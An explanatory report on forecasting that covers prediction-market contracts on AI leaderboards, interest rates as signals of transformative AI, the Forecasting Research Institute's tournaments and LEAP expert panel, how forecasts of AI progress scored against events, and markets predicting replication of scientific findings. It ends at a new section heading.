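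The samples also leave out the contracts that would be most informative about a market's reach. Bürgi and colleagues dropped contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or with final buy and sell offers more than 20 cents apart. Even among the rest, the median contract attracted only about $9,000 of trading, and 42% had a usable price only on closing day. Questions that nobody listed or traded do not appear. There are also far fewer tests of accuracy than trades, since the 588 million trades on Polymarket concern about 255,000 events, of which only 1,016 were in technology.

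Sports are an odd test of a forecasting method because leagues try to keep matches even. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. The post argues that geopolitics leaves more room for skill, since some geopolitical events are far more predictable than any match between professional teams. That seems right, so a small advantage in sports doesn't imply a small one elsewhere. Heavy trading on sports also isn't evidence that markets are accurate on other subjects.

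### Contracts on AI

The best-known AI contracts are on which company or model will top a public leaderboard. Others are on outcomes that the companies involved control, namely release dates and whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. Robinhood's page for the contract *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* also lists contracts on the price of computing with Nvidia chips and on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

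Monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) show that the top-model contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket are small markets. In July 2026, trading in them came to about $9.9 million, or roughly $1 in every $5,000 traded on the two exchanges. In October, Polymarket's monthly contract drew $4.2 million, down from $36 million in December 2025, and Kalshi's drew less than $100,000.

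Under the rules in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, each contract names one model and pays $1 if that model ranks first on the Arena text leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a given date. Arena shows users two answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. The contract uses a ranking called "Rank (UB)", which places a model behind only those that are better by a statistically clear margin, so several models can tie for first. The higher Arena score breaks the tie, followed by the number of votes and then the earlier release date. Later corrections to the leaderboard don't count.

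An official deciding whether to require safety tests might ask which company will have the most capable AI at the end of the year, how far ahead it will be, and whether its system could help someone attack a power grid. Kalshi's December contract on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the favourite in late November, answers a much narrower question:

- It measures which answers users like, not what a model can do. The exchanges also use the leaderboard without its correction for style, so length and formatting can help a model win.
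- It leaves out any model that a company keeps for its own use, however capable.
- A lead of one point pays as much as a lead of a hundred.
- It covers one model and not its maker. On 24 November Carbon scored 1,539, and the next two models, at 1,528 and 1,523, were Google's as well. If either overtakes Carbon by 31 December, the Carbon contract will pay nothing even though Google is still first.

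This last problem has already occurred. In July, September and October 2026, every model contract that Kalshi had listed settled at No, because some other model came first. Polymarket's contracts name companies, and they paid out on Anthropic, Anthropic and Google. Polymarket has its own oddities. It checks the leaderboard at noon, two hours after Kalshi. If two companies are still tied after comparing scores, the winner is the one whose name comes first in the alphabet, a rule that also appears in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*

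These contracts suit an exchange, which needs a result that nobody can dispute. A leaderboard checked at a fixed minute provides one. A question about dangerous capabilities would need expert judges, and traders would have to trust them.

### Disputes and inside information

Even simple events can be hard to settle under a market's rules. After the argument over whether Cardi B had performed at the Super Bowl, Kalshi settled its contract at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, according to Fortune (2026). So a contract meant to pay $1 or nothing paid a fraction that depended on the traders' own guesses. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes rare cases of people threatening journalists over news that would cost them money, but presents traders who exploit rules that differ from a question's ordinary meaning as the more common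 danger. When the rules differ in this way, a price can accurately forecast the ruling even if it is a poor forecast of the event.

Inside information can make a price more accurate, but other traders who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading or demand better prices. The study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts flagged 1,950 that opened shortly before one event and went quiet after it. According to crypto.news, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found the clearest signs of possible insider trading in contracts on military activity. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the biggest winners' profits. These findings are compatible because insiders can dominate a few contracts without earning much of the exchange's total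 profit.

AI contracts look especially exposed to insider trading. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) measured how far prices moved after each of 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that informed trading was stronger in "single-name" markets, such as those on one company, than in broad ones. Hundreds of employees may know when an AI company plans to release a model. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. A sudden rise in the price of a release-date contract may therefore reflect a leak rather than a forecast. Such a rise is useful to a reader who wants the date, but it isn't evidence that the market could predict something no insider knows.

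### The rules in the United States

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts as financial products. It licensed Kalshi in November 2020. Kalshi won a court case against the CFTC in 2024 that made election contracts legal, according to AIBM's *Prediction Markets Landscape Scan 2026* (2026). A 2010 law lets the CFTC prohibit contracts on war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Those subjects include much of what governments most want to forecast.

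Polymarket runs two exchanges. The CFTC regulates its new US exchange, but not the international one, which Americans can reach by disguising their location. In April 2026 the international exchange handled $9 billion of trading and the US one $1.3 billion. Federal rules against fraud can apply to employees who trade on their employer's secrets, but are hard to enforce when accounts are anonymous.

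States and cities have objected to the sports contracts and to how the companies sell them. Gouker (2026), in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*, reports that in November Utah moved to dismiss criminal charges against Kalshi, while the New York City Council accused prediction markets of deceptive marketing and found that young people and individual account holders suffered disproportionate losses. The Council plans a hearing on 14 December on a law to regulate that marketing. Most of the industry's trading is in sports, so a successful challenge to those contracts could also shrink the exchanges that list contracts on other subjects.

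### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Stock and bond markets are far larger than any prediction market, and their prices may contain forecasts of AI that no contract asks for. In a 2023 essay called *AGI and the EMH*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise well before transformative AI arrives. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers must offer higher rates. A standard version of the relationship is

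real interest rate = ρ + γg + h

Here ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and h is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and h is zero, the rate is 3%.

If investors see a 20% chance that AI will make everyone ten times richer within ten years, and otherwise expect growth of 2%, the ten-year rate should be about 4.9% under the same assumptions. If they instead see a 20% chance of extinction within ten years, it should be about 5.2%. Either prospect raises the rate, so a forecast based on interest rates avoids the payout problem that makes an extinction contract worthless. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low long-term rates of the time that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

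One reply is that interest rates also respond to government borrowing and central banks, so a rise of two points would not identify AI as the cause. Another is that the formula assumes the people who set bond prices will share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, as might people who think owning capital will matter more afterwards, and this saving would push rates down. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term US bond yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. That could mean investors expected less growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, but it could also reflect extra saving.

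The market may also be wrong. An investor who expects transformative AI in 15 years can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for a decade before other investors agree. Maresca's trader with the five-year contract faced a similar problem. Interest rates are therefore useful for testing the claim that investors already expect a transformation, but they are weak evidence about whether one will happen.

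Stock prices are even harder to interpret. A chipmaker's share price depends on how much AI firms spend, how much of that the chipmaker keeps as profit, and the interest rate investors use to value future profits. Transformative AI could raise all three, but a higher interest rate would lower the share price.

### Reports of AI trading profits

If AI forecasters are better than the market, they should be able to make money from it. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. It also reports that another company, FutureSearch, claims to be beating the stock market, and repeats a figure of 25% that its author had heard. It accepts both claims but shows no trading records for either.

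The Kalshi story is arithmetically possible. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money about 57,000 times. Suppose the AI keeps finding contracts that cost 50 cents and have a 60% chance of paying $1, and stakes a fifth of its money on each. Its money would typically grow about 2% per bet, so it would need about 540 successive bets, or between two and three a day. The bets would become hard to place near the end, because a fifth of $2 million is $400,000, while the median contract that Bürgi and colleagues studied attracted about $9,000 in total. The AI would have had to spread its money over many contracts, which software does well. The founder said he couldn't repeat the result, because his AI had taken most of the easy profits and rivals were competing for the rest.

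Luck could produce such a story if enough people tried. Somebody who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. Polymarket has had about 2.5 million accounts, so if every account holder had tried this, around 43 could have succeeded without any skill. Few people gamble like that, and far fewer run AI trading companies, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result if the founder's figures are right. But founders whose systems lost money don't usually talk about them at conferences, and a company that runs several accounts can describe only its best one.

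Even a verified profit would not show that the AI forecasts better than the best humans. A program that checks hundreds of neglected contracts a week can profit from wrong prices that any careful person would have corrected if the few dollars to be made were worth the time. An auditor could learn more by registering a group of AI traders in advance, giving each a fixed stake, and publishing the results of every account, including those that lost all their money.

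## Tournaments and expert panels on AI: what was asked and how the forecasts scored

Prediction-market contracts on AI mostly pay out according to leaderboard rankings and release dates. Forecasts on larger questions, such as how AI will change the economy or whether it could kill much of humanity, come mainly from organisations that ask people directly. Some of those forecasts have now been scored, and most of the scored forecasts about AI's abilities were too low.

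### A tournament designed to change minds

From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes them as two groups with different claims to knowledge about humanity's future. The experts knew the subjects and the superforecasters had good scores on short-term questions, but neither qualification guarantees good judgment about the year 2100.

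Participants first made forecasts alone. They next worked in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams where experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its arguments and could revise its forecasts. The Institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Since nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, the Institute also asked people to predict other participants' answers, which it could check straight away.

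These were the median estimates at the end. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that participants who shared evidence and weighed it carefully should have ended up closer together. They suggest that participants instead looked for confirmation of what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them for decades. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts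 for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

The first of those findings also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities should give low short-term and high long-term probabilities. The second is harder to explain away, because predicting other participants' answers requires no view about AI.

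In a smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to find out what would change their minds. The "concerned" group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would shift their views the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

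### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of these concerned AI's performance on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
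| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did clearly better on these four, though they also gave each result less than a 50% chance. Across all 38 questions, the advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The Institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes the result as parity.

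Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

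Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, which makes the no-change rule look better than it is. Sempere (2023) had warned about this in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, using the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. In a year without the catastrophe, a forecaster who says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is perfect), while one who says 0% gets 0. Over ten years, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that the catastrophe never happens and the forecaster who ignores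 the risk has the better record.

Accuracy on the 38 short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about any of the long-term risks. The Institute had hoped that short-term scores would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the accurate forecasters included both worried and unworried people, so no one can use the scores to choose between a 3% chance of extinction from AI and a 0.38% chance.

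### A standing panel of experts

The tournament collected its participants' forecasts in a single long exercise. LEAP, the standing panel behind the Millennium Prize forecasts, asks the same people new questions in regular waves, so it can also record how they change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that introduced it, covers 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. The panel is due to continue through 2028.

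The panel's early questions covered topics from mathematics to companionship. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and driverless vehicles to provide 20% of US rideshare trips, up from 0.27%. The median forecast for white-collar employment was 2% growth, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons.

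Forecasts differed little between professions, and most of the disagreement was among experts in the same profession. Of 408 comparisons between the four kinds of expert, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists and industry staff gave much the same answers, despite economists' reputation for scepticism about AI and industry staff's reputation for enthusiasm.

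In April and May 2026, for LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's answers barely changed.

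The eighth wave also included a question on whether and when a majority of panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of majority agreement before 2100. Assuming it did happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

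The 2050 date marks an even chance of AGI only on the assumption that it arrives this century. The forecast chance of that is 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%. All these answers predate the AI proofs of autumn 2026.

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about harm. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Institute reports the chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The medians were 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. For a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, the experts gave separate answers for worlds with slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030:

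| AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts in the ninth wave also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, though a reader interested in whether governments will intervene would probably consider it an intervention.

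### The question the panel's critics corrected

The panel's best-known finding came from a misreading of its own question. The first wave described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one when asked in December 2030. The white paper originally reported the experts' average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that the world would be closest to that scenario.

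Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote for "rapid" is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Another forecaster might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 26% of panelists will call it rapid. He gives the same answer, although he sees no chance of clearly rapid progress.

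Bouchard had also noticed that the white paper left out the words "best matching". Those words matter because even the slow scenario includes a good deal of progress, such as household robots that can unload a dishwasher, and anyone who expected less still had to choose "slow".

In November 2025 the Institute corrected the wording of the white paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction affects only one of the 18 questions, but it was the question closest to what most readers wanted to know. The Institute had asked about a future vote because a forecast of a vote can be resolved, unlike a forecast of "rapid progress", but some panelists probably misread it as a simpler question.

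### Economists and AI researchers

A later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used similar scenarios but asked respondents directly how likely each one was. It surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. Even so, the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run.

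In the rapid-progress scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Under that scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55%. Experts as a whole attributed about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. These are large changes, but the US grew at a similar rate after the Second World War. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure bottlenecks as reasons not to expect more dramatic effects.

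The study's most useful result concerns where the disagreement lies. An economist's overall forecast depends on how likely she thinks rapid progress is and on what she thinks it would do. Suppose three economists all expect 2% growth without rapid progress:

- The first gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects it to bring 3% growth. Her overall forecast is 2.2%.
- The second gives it a 40% chance with the same effect, for a forecast of 2.4%.
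- The third gives it a 20% chance but expects 10% growth, for a forecast of 3.6%.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that experts' long-run disagreements are mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it will arrive. If so, scoring their forecasts of AI's abilities will not reveal much about which of them is right on economic growth.

AI researchers gave the slowest forecast on mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is December 2035. Only 17 people had answered that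 question, and its terms are stricter, since the AI has to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the result.

### Forecasts against events

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did the same for the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most of the table comes from these two sources. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematical problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming tasks. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes with a given success rate. Length here means how long a human expert needs for the task. The revenue figures are yearly rates.

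| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest respondents) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, on LEAP) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey; Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
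| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest respondents) | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Problem in 2026 | 5% (leading forecasters, summer 2026) | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in September |
| When AI solves a problem of that kind | About 2054 (AI researchers, 2024) | 2026 |
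| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) attributes the 5% forecast to both top human forecasters and AI systems. That forecast scores 0.90 on the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), though a single score proves little. Dan Mayland's 2% is not directly comparable because it was for LEAP's stricter question, which is still open.

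Some of the misses are smaller than they look. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* pointed out that the relevant part of LiveCodeBench Pro had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five of them, and the experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. The difference of about three problems put the score above the forecast for the end of 2026 and level with the experts' forecast for 2030.

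METR's longest time horizons are imprecise too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that models would reach 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, so one more doubling would meet her forecast. But the 95% range for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the test contains few very long tasks. Her forecast does look too low, but the estimate is too imprecise to show by how much.

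Half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, a far more bullish view than most of the public held. They had the best record on benchmarks. Besides FrontierMath, they were close on a test of machine-learning research (1.1 forecast, 1.13 achieved), too high on a set of programming problems (88% forecast, 80.9% achieved), and too low on cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% achieved). They did worse on questions about society. Revenue was nearly twice what they expected. They forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical and biological risk, which it did.

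People who publicly predicted very fast progress sometimes overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised their estimate to about 75%, which means a year of the scenario's progress takes 16 months. Todd puts the figure between 70% and 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

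Forecasts of small early effects on the economy have been accurate so far. The forecasters deserve some credit, since several AI company leaders were predicting upheaval, but the no-change rule would have given much the same forecast. The totals could also hide changes for particular groups. Studies cited by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues reach different conclusions about whether AI has reduced hiring of young workers in the most exposed occupations.

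Benchmarks may also exaggerate how quickly AI becomes useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This doesn't make the low benchmark forecasts any more accurate, because they were predictions of benchmark results. But someone who gave a low number because real work is messier than a test may have understood AI better than their score suggests.

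### Why so many forecasts were too low

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, though he adds that some experts see no problem. Four explanations are worth taking seriously, and more than one may be true.

Forecasters using Tetlock's method start from base rates, and a base rate drawn from slower decades will be too low when progress speeds up. Sempere suggested in 2023 that forecasters had adapted to a period of technological stagnation. Todd writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, which was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. The problem was more specific to AI than a general reliance on base rates, because the same habit served forecasters well on GDP and employment, and the tournament's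 participants were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

Some forecasters may have read benchmark percentages as if progress were linear. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. The first rise roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, from 1:49 to 1:24, and the second slightly more than doubles them, from 1:9 to 1:4.

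Thinking in odds would have helped with FrontierMath, but forecasters would still have had to decide whether OpenAI's o3 model was a one-off jump or part of the trend. The best published score was 24% at the start of 2025, after o3 was announced, and 40.7% at the end of the year, so the odds had multiplied by about 2.2. The same growth in 2026 would give a score of 60%, much better than Todd's forecast of 32% but still far below the 94% that AI reached by September. Measured from the 2% score just before o3, the odds had multiplied by about 34, and repeating that growth would give 96%. Failing to think in odds also can't explain every low forecast, since forecasts in hours and dollars were too low as well.

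A simpler possibility is that many forecasters didn't know enough about AI. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the AI results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, and the AI Digest respondents, who followed the field closely, were close on most benchmarks. But following the trend lines from month to month seems to have helped more than knowing how the models work. The researchers who answered 2054 had published at the leading AI conferences, and LEAP's computer scientists gave much the same forecasts as its economists.

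Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, says that the forecasters with the best reputations on AI gained their advantage by trusting straight-line trends on logarithmic graphs, even when the projections sounded like science fiction. In Nardo's account, one of their best-known early scenarios, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was mostly right about technology and mostly wrong about politics, geopolitics and culture.

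It is also hard to separate knowledge from optimism, because people who expect fast progress do well in a year of fast progress, whether or not they understand why. Sempere notes that his own group of successful short-term forecasters, Samotsvety, was relatively bullish on AI, while the superforecasters the Institute had recruited were more bearish. The reported view of superforecasters therefore depends on which ones are asked. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate, which is slight evidence that optimism alone does not explain accuracy.

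The last explanation is that people have counted one surprise many times. The tournament's four AI results are closely related, because better ways of training language models raise scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading at the same time. If the results were unrelated, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. But if one breakthrough brought all four, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Each group would then have missed only once, which would be ordinary bad luck for the experts and worse luck for the superforecasters.

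This defence works better for 2022 than for later years. A forecaster who learns properly from a surprise should be about as likely to guess too high as too low the next time. By spring 2026, LEAP's panelists had seen AI beat forecasts on several benchmarks, yet AI nearly reached their median forecast of its December time horizon before the survey had closed. Todd thinks he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecast of six hours for the same measure looks about right. One person's account of his own improvement is weak evidence, but it suggests that people could learn to avoid the error.

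### A record that could separate the explanations

More examples of benchmark forecasts that missed won't show which of these explanations is right, since all four predict such misses. Writers are also more likely to report large misses than accurate forecasts. A better record would start from a list of questions fixed in advance, with every result published.

The list should include other technologies that have improved quickly, such as batteries and solar panels. If forecasts for those are also too low, the reliance on base rates is probably to blame, but probably not if only the AI forecasts are too low. LEAP could easily test the effect of percentages by showing a random half of its panel past scores as percentages and the other half the same scores as odds, then comparing their forecasts. It could test the effect of knowledge in the same way, by giving a random half a short briefing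 on recent trends. If the briefing raised every forecast, including those for benchmarks that then stalled, it would have made the forecasters more optimistic rather than better informed.

Testing whether the misses came from a single surprise requires results from more years. Adding questions within a year helps less, because one new training method may raise scores on twenty benchmarks at once. If panelists have learned from their misses, and each year's news is unrelated to the last, their typical forecast should be too low in about half of the years. LEAP has three year-ends left before it finishes in 2028. Well-adjusted forecasters would be too low in all three about one time in eight, so that result would only suggest that the panelists had not learned.

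## Forecasting scientific results: surveys, markets and AI models

Forecasts about AI are hard to grade partly because one breakthrough can settle many questions at once. Experiments in separate laboratories depend on each other much less, so their results come closer to being independent tests of forecasting skill. Forecasters can also read an experiment's method before anyone knows the result, and outsiders can answer the same questions as specialists.

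### Trading and asking about the same replications

In much of this research, people forecast whether published findings will replicate, meaning that researchers who repeat the experiment with new participants will get the same result. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Researchers first gave each finding a probability of replicating. They then had up to two weeks to trade contracts on the same findings through an automated market maker, and their winnings were worth real money. Gordon and colleagues left out anyone who answered the survey but never traded, so both methods drew on the same people.

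A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original (one project used a much stricter significance threshold). In the table, a forecast is right if it was on the correct side of 50%.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
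| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The overall gap is seven findings, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Gordon and colleagues found a clearer difference in the average distance between forecast and outcome, which was 0.384 for markets and 0.423 for surveys. But exaggeration improves scores on that measure, and market prices were further from 50% than the survey averages. The published averages, spreads and correlations imply Brier scores of about 0.19 for markets and 0.21 for surveys on the 0-to-1 scale, where answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. So trading probably helped a little. The surveys were simple averages, though, and in the geopolitical experiments, simple averages were also less accurate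 than markets until researchers weighted people by their track records. The traders also had the advantage of seeing one another's prices.

Both methods were too optimistic, with average forecasts of 63% and 61% when 49% of the findings replicated. Pessimistic forecasts were more reliable. Only three of the 31 findings that the markets priced below 50% replicated, while 25 of those priced higher failed. Some of those 25 effects may still be real, because two of the projects had about a 10% chance of missing even a real effect of the original size.

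The p-values in the original papers predicted replication surprisingly well compared with the surveys and markets. A p-value is the chance of getting data at least as extreme as the study's if there were no real effect. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the rest 28% of the time. A crude rule that predicted success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets, and it takes a minute to apply and needs no traders. Market prices did contain some further information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the rule.

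A project on early COVID-19 research tested the rule more directly by using p-values to set the market's opening prices. According to *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the opening prices were right 76% of the time, the final prices 69% and the surveys 72%. Those percentages imply only about 30 tested claims, so the final prices were right on about two fewer claims than the opening prices. That difference is too small to show that trading reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that trading improved it.

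More recent studies also find that markets and surveys give similar answers. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reported a correlation of 0.90 between prices and average survey answers across 41 experiments. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that outcomes correlated more strongly with prices (0.43) than with survey answers (0.26), but with 28 studies both estimates are very imprecise. If an organiser has already run a survey, a market would probably add little information.

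### DARPA's 3,000 papers

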